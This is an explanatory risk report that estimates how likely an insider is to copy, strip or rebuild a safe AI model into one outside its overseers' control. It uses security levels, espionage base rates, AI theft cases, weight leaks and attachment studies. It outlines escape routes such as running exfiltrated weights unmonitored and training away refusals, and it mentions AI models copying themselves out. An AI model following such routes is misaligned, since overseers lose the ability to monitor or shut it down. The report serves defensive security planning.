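# Could someone with access secretly build a dangerous AI from a safe one? Estimating and bounding the probability

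## What is the risk, and what would have to happen for it to come about?

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents consist mainly of numbers. Training adjusts billions of them until the model performs well, and the finished set, called the weights, holds nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Like a bank or a weapons laboratory, a company that has trained a safe system therefore has to guard something that some of its own staff need access to.

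Someone with access to an AI system might secretly copy, alter or rebuild it. They might do so for money, for a foreign government, or because of a grievance, a conviction about how people ought to treat AI, or an emotional bond with that particular system strong enough to affect what they do for it (called "attachment" from here on). In each case they start with a system that behaves well where it is, which this report calls the "known system" and older writing called a "friendly AI". The overseer is the company, board or regulator that answers for the known system's security, and it would like to know the probability that someone will use the system to build a dangerous one. No published study estimates that probability from end to end, so an overseer has to define the event exactly and then assemble the estimate from parts.

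### The event

The risk is that an insider secretly produces a working AI system that is outside the overseer's control and can do serious harm, and that nobody stops it in time.

An insider is a person who misuses access that the organisation properly gave them. This definition excludes hackers who break in unaided and AI models that copy themselves to computers outside the organisation, although *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat such models as insiders too.

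This event differs from other things a rogue employee might do because the AI ends up outside the overseer's control. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes insiders who misuse a company's internal models, copy them out or maliciously modify them. An employee who plans a cyberattack on the company's own servers may cause great damage, but the overseer can still cut that employee off. Once a copy of the model runs elsewhere, the developer can no longer monitor it or shut it off. An insider who gives the weights to a foreign service, or to a friend with a rack of processors, also counts because the result is the same.

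Serious harm here means harm on the scale of biological weapons development and large cyberattacks, the examples Delaney and colleagues list. The test is what the system can do, regardless of what its holder intends. The theft of a model too weak to help cause such harm is only a commercial loss.

### What there is to take

A thief would want a model's weights because they hold the result of its expensive training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights pays none of this. The study lists only two other requirements for abusing a stolen model. The thief needs computing power to run it, which the study put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the architecture, the structure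 the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the stolen file.

Source code and the architecture are much smaller than the weights and harder to keep secret. RAND points out that an engineer can leave with an architecture memorized, and that many more people need to know it than need the weights. But the architecture alone has none of the trained model's abilities. Knowledge of training methods is worth more because it tells the holder how to produce those abilities, but the holder must still find the data and pay for the computation, which RAND puts at thousands of processor-years for GPT-4. Model outputs are the least direct asset. A person who collects enough of them can train a new model to imitate the old one, a technique called distillation. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model's capabilities, but the experts it consulted largely agreed that nobody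 yet knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

How quickly an insider could steal these assets depends on their size. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. That is clearly true of code and design documents. A one-terabyte weights file takes about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second and more than two hours at one gigabit per second, if nothing slows or interrupts the transfer.

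### Three routes from a safe system to a dangerous one

The shortest route is to run a copy of the model unchanged. Much of what makes a commercial system safe lies outside the weights, in request filters, logs that staff review and the power to close an account, and a private copy has none of these. Developers also make and store "helpful-only" variants, without the usual safety filters, to test what a model is capable of, and an insider who took one would have no such filters to remove. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of one, a version of its Mythos Preview model, in a virology trial.

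Altering a copy takes more work. The usual alteration is safeguard removal, which means further training or editing until the model complies with requests that its makers trained it to refuse. (The discussion of what one person could build covers experiments on how little effort this takes.) A more drastic alteration changes what the system aims at. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a system whose goal is to cure cancer. Such a system is trained to raise a score, so if someone reverses the sign of the score, the same training steers it towards more cancer. The example is simplified, because reversing the score has an effect only if the system keeps optimising for it, but it shows why competence built for a good purpose carries over to a bad one.

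The third route is to rebuild the system. The insider takes at most a small file and trains a new system from knowledge of the design, perhaps using distillation. Securing the weights does not prevent this. Rebuilding is by far the most expensive route, and it adds the danger that the insider may skip the safety work that made the original safe, or attempt it and get it wrong.

### Harm that nobody intended

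Official definitions of insider risk include acts that the insider thinks are righteous or harmless. Pistillo and colleagues collect several such definitions from American agencies, including one from the National Insider Threat Task Force under which the insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

Yampolskiy made a similar distinction early in the AI literature. He sorted the ways an AI system might become dangerous by whether it happens before or after deployment, and by whether the cause is deliberate action, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own development. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used this scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes. Yampolskiy's deliberate cases include sabotage by anyone with the necessary access, "a programmer, tester, even janitor". They also include people who help a contained AI escape because they sincerely believe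 that all intelligent beings should be free. These people act deliberately but do not intend the harm that follows.

Someone attached to an AI system may act more like a liberator than a saboteur. Suppose a company plans to retire a model, and an engineer who cannot bear this takes a copy home. The engineer believes the copy is benign, and under the company's supervision it was. At home it runs without monitoring, on a machine that others may break into. If the engineer also removes refusals that seem cruel or silly, the result may be as dangerous as anything a spy would have made. Believing that the copy is good probably makes the engineer less likely to remove safeguards deliberately, but it may also make the theft easier to justify, because the engineer does not see it as theft.

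The total probability must include all these motives. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, took this approach for biotechnology. He modelled a world in which many people have the means to end civilisation, and gave each of them a yearly probability of doing so for any reason, "intended or not", including greed, hatred, gullibility and ineptitude.

### Would it be safer to publish the design?

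The problem arises only if the overseer keeps the system closed. RAND notes that once a developer has published the weights, guarding any one copy is pointless. An insider can then give outsiders nothing they don't already have. Whether a safe design should be public is an older dispute, and the arguments on both sides affect how to count the risk.

A few days after OpenAI was founded, promising to share its work with everyone, Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued against publication. It imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and is indifferent to the danger, though not necessarily malicious. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because building without testing is quicker. The hope was that the ablest researchers would side with Dr. Good and help him finish first anyway. But if Dr. Good publishes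 the principles while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them, add hardware and switch the AI on. Once the design is public, the most careless person in the world determines how soon that happens.

OpenAI's founders had earlier taken the opposite view, in an interview that Alexander quotes. Asked what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their work, Sam Altman answered that most people are good and that many AI systems in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single system, vastly more powerful than any other, with nothing to counteract it. Secrecy also reduces scrutiny. Delaney and colleagues observe that models kept inside a company get little outside testing, and some may never get any, so a flaw in the supposedly safe original can go unnoticed.

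The disagreement depends on two factual questions: how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to make a powerful system safe. If AI systems improve gradually, many holders have time to check one another, but they don't if one system leaps ahead within weeks. The difficulty of safety matters because a careless builder is a danger only if making a system safe takes care. Alexander granted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and systems are easy to control, but he thought it reckless to bet on that. In January 2016 correspondence published by Internal Tech Emails, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that if progress is sudden and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps the unscrupulous. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and Elon Musk had approved the idea, according to Fortune (2024).

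The same argument applies on a smaller scale inside a closed laboratory. Anyone with access could be a Dr. Amoral, and one is enough to cause the harm. Altman's reply also applies, since colleagues, security staff or other AI systems may stop the bad actor before the harm is done. Publication multiplies the number of people who could do harm and, if Altman is right, the number who could respond. An estimate should account for both effects.

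### The probability as a chain

Four things have to happen for the event to come about. Someone makes an attempt. That person obtains what they need. What they produce is dangerous. Nobody stops it in time. For one person in one year, the probability p of all four is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

p = P(attempt) × P(obtains | attempt) × P(dangerous | obtains) × P(not stopped | dangerous)

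Each factor is a probability given that everything to its left has already happened. The second is the chance that the sort of employee who tries to get the weights out could do so, and that employee may know the controls better than most. The last factor applies only to people who have already evaded the file's safeguards, and they are likely to be good at staying hidden afterwards.

Some invented numbers show what goes wrong when an overseer forgets this. Let half of all attempts come from skilled people, who succeed in obtaining the weights 50% of the time and, if they do, escape being stopped 80% of the time. Let the other half come from clumsy people, with 10% and 20%. Averaged over everyone who tries, the chance of obtaining the weights is 30% and the chance of escaping is 50%, which multiply to 15%. The true figure is 21%, because nearly all the people who get as far as the last step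 are skilled, and for that group the chance of escape is 70%. (Such dependence has larger consequences for an upper bound, which is where it gets its full treatment.)

This approach has a precedent in nuclear security. Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) multiplies the chances that a terrorist group tries to acquire nuclear material, succeeds, turns it into a usable weapon and delivers it. To account for several ways of acquiring the material, it multiplies each one's chance of being chosen by its chance of success, then adds the products. The same method works for the routes above. If 80% of attempts targeted the weights and 35% of those succeeded, while the other 20% were rebuilds and 10% of those succeeded, the second factor would be 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.30. These figures are also only illustrative.

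Bunn's best-known result is a 29% probability of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade. He offered it as a numerical example based on one plausible set of inputs. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a security think tank's note on Bunn's article, lists two capable groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in a given year. That comes to six expected attempts in ten years, so the 29% implies that roughly one attempt in eighteen ends in an attack. Halving the assumed rate of attempts lowers the estimate to about 16%, even if security stays the same.

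### From one person to many

If each person has probability p of causing the event, each has probability 1 − p of not causing it. When n people act independently, the chance that none of them causes it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For small values this is close to n × p, so twice as many people means nearly twice the risk. Sotos treated time in the same way, raising the yearly survival probability to the power of holders times years. This exponent is the number of person-years, where one person-year is one person holding access for one year. He stated that the calculation assumes the holders act independently and that neither their number nor their individual probability changes over the period.

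Some people are riskier than others, and the formula can account for this. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence (2021)* multiplies separately for each group of people who share the same probability. It also gives a rule for doing this in one's head, which is to count a person with six times the ordinary probability as six ordinary people.

### Security levels, in outline

An attempt's chance of success depends on how well the weights are protected, and RAND's scale is a common way to describe that protection. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the attackers a system should be able to withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations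 of the most capable states, but in 2024 RAND judged that it was not yet achievable.

RAND's scale covers insiders only from the third level, SL3. RAND leaves them out of SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system protected to that standard. A laboratory that truthfully reports SL2 has therefore made no claim about protection against its own staff. Even a claim to a higher level may cover only some insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company said its safeguards could not then defend against sophisticated insiders.

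The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights would not be secure until that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

### An illustrative laboratory

The following example shows how the factors combine, with every input assumed for easy arithmetic. Two hundred people at a laboratory can read a one-terabyte weights file. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to steal it, and the overseer is considering the next five years.

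Two hundred people working for five years make 1,000 person-years. At a rate of one attempt per 10,000 person-years, that gives 0.1 expected attempts and a 9.5% chance of at least one. If an attempt obtains the weights with probability 0.3, the result is dangerous with probability 0.8, and nobody stops it in time with probability 0.5, then each attempt has a 0.12 chance of succeeding, and the expected number of successes is 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012. The full formula, with p = 0.000012 over 1,000 person-years, also gives a probability of about 1.2%. For a regulator overseeing ten such laboratories, the chance of at least one success is about 11%.

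The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in its last row.

| Assumption changed | Probability over five years |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Attempt rate of 1 in 1,000 a year | 11% |
| Attempt rate of 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.12% |
| 20 people with access instead of 200 | 0.12% |
| Chance of obtaining the weights 0.03 instead of 0.3 | 0.12% |
| Chance of obtaining the weights 1 | 3.9% |
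| Result certain to be dangerous | 1.5% |
| Nobody ever stops it | 2.4% |
| All three later factors at 1 | 9.5% |

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them roughly doubles the probability, but some have more room to change than others. The chance that the result is dangerous is already 0.8, so raising it to 1 would add only a quarter to the total. Even if all three later factors were certain, the probability could not exceed the 9.5% chance that somebody tries. The attempt rate has much more room to rise. An overseer could easily misjudge the rate of so rare an act by a factor of ten in either direction, which would put the probability anywhere from about one in a thousand to one in nine. Evidence about the attempt rate is therefore the most valuable. Headcount and the chance of obtaining the weights are the factors an overseer can choose to reduce, and a tenfold cut in either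 lowers the probability by the same amount.

*Probability of Attempted Armed Theft of Nuclear Weapons* (Nelson and Nelson, 2011) reports that nuclear security analysts commonly set the attempt rate to one and so compute the risk assuming an attack occurs. For the illustrative laboratory, that gives a risk of 12% per attempt. A per-attempt figure is good enough for choosing between two vault designs at one site. But as Nelson and Nelson point out, it doesn't help in dividing a budget between sites that face different threats, or in crediting a measure that deters people from trying. An overseer deciding whether 200 people is too many also needs to know how often people try.

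The average can also hide one person who is much more likely than the others to make an attempt. Suppose one of the 200 has a 1 in 100 chance of making an attempt each year, while the other 199 stay at 1 in 10,000. Expected attempts then rise from 0.1 to about 0.15, and the five-year probability rises from 1.2% to about 1.8%.

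## How often do trusted people steal what they guard?

An overseer knows less about the attempt rate than about any other factor in the chain. The illustrative laboratory's rate of 1 in 10,000 a year is an assumption, and AI companies are too young to have a long record that could replace it. Governments have such a record, because millions of people have guarded state secrets over many decades and some have sold them or given them away.

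### A count of known spies

PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department, keeps a database of Americans who betrayed such secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to describe 209 people. Besides convicted spies, Herbig's criteria cover people who tried and failed, fled or died before trial, or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, as well as leakers such as Edward Snowden. About a quarter of the 67 who began in 1990 or later never managed to pass anything on. The total is therefore closer to a count of attempts than of successful thefts, which suits the first factor of the chain.

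To calculate a rate, we also need the number of people who could have done the same. Of the 209, 138 held a security clearance (official permission to see classified information) when they began, 62 held none, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Only the 138 belong in a rate for cleared staff. In the Stanford News interview *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Scott Sagan cites a government figure of 5.1 million clearance holders in 2014. The table uses this figure for all 69 years, which assumes the number stayed constant, and sorts the cases by when each person began.

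| Espionage began | Known cases with a clearance | Person-years (assuming 5.1 million holders) | Cases per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 168 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 51 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 133 million | 1 in 3.6 million |
| Whole period | 138 | 352 million | 1 in 2.55 million |

In an average year, about one cleared person in 2.5 million began spying and later became known as a spy. If the cleared population averaged only half the 2014 figure, the rate doubles to about one in 1.3 million. Chance adds less uncertainty, since with 138 cases it would move the rate by only about 17% either way.

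The choice of decade matters more than either. The 1980s rate is over three times that of the periods before and after, and Herbig describes an influx of young would-be spies from the military in those years, who often failed. An overseer who uses the long-run average is assuming that the next five years will not be like the 1980s.

At the long-run rate, the illustrative laboratory's 1,000 person-years would bring a 0.04% chance of an attempt, compared with 9.5% at the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000. The two figures differ by a factor of about 255, so which is closer to the truth for AI staff matters a great deal.

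### Why the count is a floor

Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that have never become public, and still more that nobody has uncovered. PERSEREC's first report, in 1992, covered 117 Americans who had spied during the Cold War. The 2017 edition lists 142 who began before 1990, at least 25 more. Wider criteria may explain part of the increase, but Herbig confirms that some of the additions are earlier spies who became known only later. Since a few spied for decades before anyone noticed, the list is probably least complete for people who began shortly before 2015.

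The criteria also leave out a clerk who takes secret papers home but shows them to nobody and never intends to, because that clerk is not a spy. This omission matters here. An AI version of the database would, for the same reason, leave out an engineer who takes home a copy of a model because the company plans to retire it.

Hidden cases could raise the rate a lot, but probably not by a factor of 255. If the public record includes only one spy in ten, the true rate is about 1 in 255,000. For the rate to reach 1 in 10,000, about 35,000 cleared Americans would have to have started spying between 1947 and 2015, with all but 138 missing from the public record, which is hard to believe. If the rate for AI staff is anywhere near 1 in 10,000, most of the difference must come from how their situation differs from that of cleared government employees.

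### How AI staff differ from cleared staff

One difference is the value of the access. A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, but many of the 5.1 million probably handle little that a foreign government would pay for. All 200 people at the illustrative laboratory can read the one file that matters. Herbig's figures suggest that the value of access matters, because 95 of the 138 held a top-secret clearance or higher. If three in ten cleared people held clearances at that level (an assumed share), their rate was about 1 in 1.1 million, against 1 in 5.7 million for other cleared people.

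Weaker vetting probably also raises the rate of theft among AI staff. Governments investigate people before clearing them, and most AI staff have never gone through anything comparable. But in his interview, Sagan calls it a common error to assume that background checks solve the problem, because people change and a check captures only their state of mind at the time. If clearance investigations filter out fewer future thieves than hoped, the lack of them raises the AI rate by less.

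On the evidence so far, AI engineers face lighter penalties than spies. The prison terms that Herbig lists for spies without clearances run from five months to life, and several exceed ten years. The one AI engineer whose conviction is described below received less than a year. AI engineers also have more places to take what they know, because competitors and new companies will lawfully pay for the same expertise. This makes it harder to tell changing jobs from stealing.

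Other differences suggest a lower rate. Foreign intelligence services have spent decades recruiting government staff. Of the spies who began since 1990, 40% were recruited, most of them by an intelligence service. AI companies have been worth recruiting from for only a few years. Weights are also harder to steal than many secrets. Ten of the 62 spies without a clearance relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers.

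However, people can memorise training methods, so an overseer should count former employees among those who could attempt the rebuilding route. The illustrative figure of 200 does not include them.

Together, these unquantified differences make it likely that the rate for AI staff is above 1 in 2.5 million, but we can't tell from them whether it is ten times higher or a thousand times higher.

### Two cases from AI companies

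Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer. An early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him when the uploads began, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China.

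Ding took more than 2,000 pages of files describing Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but no model weights. The files would be useful for the rebuilding route, and Ding seems to have seen them that way. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated for his company, which mentions experience with Google's computing platform and then says "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

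In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

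On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, and in October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. The partial acquittal matters little for a base rate, because an insider took the secrets regardless of who stood to gain from them.

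The other case is still an allegation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept private conversations. According to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

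Prosecutors have since claimed that they found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that they also allege he uploaded some of these to Dropbox. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

The suspicion of spying has weakened. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, although they claimed to have found trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence intends to ask for a delay.

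Until there is a verdict, an overseer can calculate the rate both with and without this case. Even a conviction would establish only eavesdropping, not the theft of a model. The allegation is still relevant to deciding whom to count. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to use the conference room. Recording executives as they discuss technical research requires a building pass but no permission to read files, so a laboratory's list of people with file access would not include everyone who could try this.

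Neither man would appear in Herbig's database even if every allegation against both were true, because it covers only American citizens. Still, at the government rate of 1 in 2.5 million a year, an industry with 100,000 people in comparable positions (an assumed number) would have one known case every 25 years on average. The Ding case came earlier than that rate suggests. This could be bad luck, and people notice an industry's first case because it happened, but it is some evidence that AI staff steal more often than cleared officials spy.

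### Stolen weights and leaked weights

The theft that matters most here is theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented instance of it as of December 2025. The court cases of 2026 do not change this, since Ding took designs and documents, and OpenAI reports no sign that Alfozan took weights.

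The finding covers only "confirmed, publicly documented" cases. For a theft to qualify, someone has to notice it, the company has to confirm it, and the news has to become public. Companies have reasons to keep thefts quiet, and the same review notes that some developers have made no public security commitments. A theft from one of those developers might never be counted.

Model weights have leaked, however. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

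These leaks are compatible with the finding because nobody needed to break in. The developers gave out the weights and a recipient passed them on, though for LLaMA this is only the likely explanation, since nobody has publicly identified the leaker. A security team that counts intrusions would record no theft in either case, but for this report's purposes both look like insider events.

No insider is publicly known to have taken the weights of a leading closed model out of the company that made it. But people trusted with weights have released them at least once and probably twice, and in the LLaMA case it took about a week. Neither model came close to meeting the test of serious harm, so there is still no recorded case of the whole event, from attempt to uncontained danger. That is because the models were weak, not because the recipients were loyal.

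The leaks also show that counting only the 200 people on a laboratory's own staff may leave out others with access. A customer's employees who can read the weights add person-years of access, and the developer did not hire them and may not know their names.

### What a clean record proves

If an organisation has seen no theft in n person-years of monitoring, it can estimate how high the theft rate could be without making that record surprising. This is better than dividing zero thefts by n, which gives a rate of zero that nobody should believe.

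Let r be the probability of a theft in one person-year, the same for everyone. The chance of n person-years without a theft is (1 − r)^n, which for small r is very close to e^(−nr). The higher the rate, the less likely the clean record. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−nr) = 0.05, so nr = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for attempts or for completed thefts, as long as the record and the forecast count the same thing.

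The illustrative laboratory accumulates 1,000 person-years in five years. If no thefts occur in that time, the 95% upper bound on the theft rate is 0.003 per person-year, which is 30 times the attempt rate assumed for the laboratory. If the true rate were at the bound, the next five years would bring three expected thefts and a 95% chance of at least one. The two 95% figures match because the bound is the rate at which a period of this length has only a 5% chance of passing without a theft, and the next period is equally long. Five years without a theft are therefore compatible, on their own, with a 95% chance of at least one in the following five.

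An organisation needs 30,000 person-years without a theft to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, or 150 years with a staff of 200. Pooling records across companies might still not reach that bound. If 5,000 people across the industry had been able to read valuable weights for four years (both numbers are assumptions) and none had stolen them, those 20,000 person-years would put the rate below about 1 in 6,700. One theft would raise the bound to 4.7/n, or about 1 in 4,200.

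The rule also assumes that any theft would have been detected. If an organisation detects only half of all thefts, a clean record counts for half as many person-years, and the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule further assumes that the next five years will resemble the last five. That is doubtful for AI, where a file that was of interest only to researchers one year may be among the company's most valuable possessions a few years later.

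### The Bayesian answer, and what drives it

A 95% bound is the highest theft rate that the record does not rule out at that confidence level. An overseer may instead want the probability of a theft, averaged over all the rates that might be true. Bayesian statistics can estimate this, but it needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before anyone saw the record.

A flat prior treats every rate as equally plausible. After n clean person-years, the plausibility of rate r is proportional to e^(−nr), and scaling it so that the total is 1 gives n·e^(−nr). At rate r, a further m person-years stay clean with probability e^(−mr). Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all values of r gives

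P(no theft in the next m) = n / (n + m)

When the future period is as long as the past one, this probability is one half. After 1,000 person-years without a theft, the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 is 50%. This is consistent with the 95% from the rule of three, because under a flat prior there is also a 95% probability that the rate lies below 3/n. The Bayesian figure is lower because it gives weight to all the rates below 3/n, many of them much smaller than that bound.

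The 50% depends more on the flat prior than on the evidence. Treating all rates as equally plausible heavily favours high rates, because it gives the range from 0 to 0.01 ten times as much weight as the range from 0 to 0.001. This is easier to see with a convenient family of priors that expresses each prior as an imagined earlier record of a thefts in b person-years. After n person-years without a theft, the chance of at least one in the next m person-years is then 1 − ((b + n)/(b + n + m))^a. The flat prior corresponds to one theft in zero person-years, which is a pessimistic starting assumption.

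The table gives the chance of at least one theft in 1,000 person-years, first based on the prior alone and then updated after 1,000 person-years without a theft.

| Prior, as an imagined earlier record | On the prior alone | After the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| One theft in no time (flat prior) | 100% | 50% |
| Half a theft in no time | 100% | 29% |
| One theft in 100 person-years | 91% | 48% |
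| One theft in 10,000 person-years (the laboratory's assumed rate) | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| One theft in 2.55 million person-years (the rate for known American spies) | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The half-theft prior, another common choice among statisticians who want to assume little, lowers the answer from 50% to 29%. The answers in the table range from 50% to 1 in 2,500, even though they all use the same clean record.

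After 1,000 person-years without a theft, someone who had expected one every 100 person-years should lower their estimated chance of a theft from 91% to 48%. The clean record barely changes the estimate of someone who had expected one every 10,000 person-years, because they already expected 1,000 person-years to pass without a theft. An overseer who believes the rate is low therefore needs other grounds for that belief, such as the espionage figures and a judgement about how far AI staff differ from cleared officials.

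### Unlikely today, likely eventually

Most members of national security organisations are loyal, so Sagan calls insider threats there "low-probability, high-consequence events". But he argues that events improbable on any one day become highly probable over the years. As evidence, he notes that hardly any major American security organisation has avoided insider threats. Each of the military services has had a spy, a dangerous leaker or a terrorist in its ranks. Insiders have seriously damaged the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, and foreign intelligence agencies have obtained nuclear weapons information through insiders at the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories.

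At the illustrative laboratory's assumed attempt rate, the chance of an attempt beginning on any given day is about 1 in 18,000. A security officer could work there for years and reasonably feel that nothing ever happens. But over 35 years, the chance of at least one attempt reaches 50%. Ten such laboratories would together face a 63% chance of at least one attempt within five years.

The time until the first case depends on the rate and the number of people, and Sagan's examples are mostly very large organisations with decades of history. At the rate for known American spies, a group of 5.1 million people would produce two new cases a year, while a laboratory of 200 would produce one in more than 12,000 years on average. His argument shows that a low daily probability isn't reassuring by itself, but it doesn't show that a small laboratory will have a thief within any period its overseer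 needs to plan for.

However, his point about background checks means that the rate may change over time. People who were reliable when the company hired them may later run into debt, fall out with a manager or change their convictions. If the rate for each person at the laboratory starts at the assumed 1 in 10,000 in the first year and rises by equal yearly steps to 5 in 10,000 in the fifth, the expected number of attempts over the five years is 0.3, compared with 0.1 at a constant rate. The chance of at least one attempt is then 26% instead of 9.5%.

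## Does strong attachment to an AI make theft more likely?

Employees can also grow attached to the AI they guard. No study has compared theft by attached and unattached staff. The closest evidence comes from chatbot users, who grow attached to an AI but lack the access needed to steal it, and from spies, who had access to secrets and sometimes felt a comparable loyalty.

### Measuring attachment

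In 2025 OpenAI and MIT reported a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured emotional dependence with a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5 (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be more dependent on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so dependence may have caused the heavier use.

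*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) describes another experiment, in which 22 participants (14.8%) had at least one of five symptoms of dependence by the end, although the average participant denied having them. People who came to see the AI as more human-like also tended to become more attached to it. The correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

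The questionnaires may be unreliable. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that some existing measures, especially those based on time spent, poorly matched participants' own accounts of whether they depended on AI. Even participants who called themselves dependent gave a median answer of only 2.5 out of 5 to a statement about always needing chatbots to be available.

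The larger problem for an overseer is that these questionnaires measure how much people need a chatbot but don't measure what they would risk to keep one.

### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

The protests over GPT-4o are some evidence of what people attached to an AI do. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users began protesting within hours, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine's Day* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked on how attached some people were to specific models and called the sudden removal a mistake.

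*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the protest's hashtag from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are not typical users.

One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that such users saw the companion as inseparable from the model and the company that ran it, so moving to another service wouldn't help and protest was their only option. Other users were looking for somewhere to move their AI partners as the model's final retirement approached, according to PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'*.

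Someone attached to an AI companion has a reason to steal its original weights if they think the companion exists only in those weights, but little reason to if they think it can be recreated on another model. An employee who wants the weights may be able to take them.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that more than 20,000 people signed against the retirement.

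In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 42% wanted access restored or maintained. Only 3.5% (976) asked for long-term preservation or independent use, such as publishing the weights or letting people run the model on their own machines. These posts were less likely than the demands for access to cite trust or an ongoing relationship (15% against 25%), and more likely to appeal to users' rights or the public good. On these figures, the demand closest to taking the model did not come mainly from attachment. But Wu, an independent researcher, used a language model to classify the posts and has not yet tested how reliably it sorted the demands.

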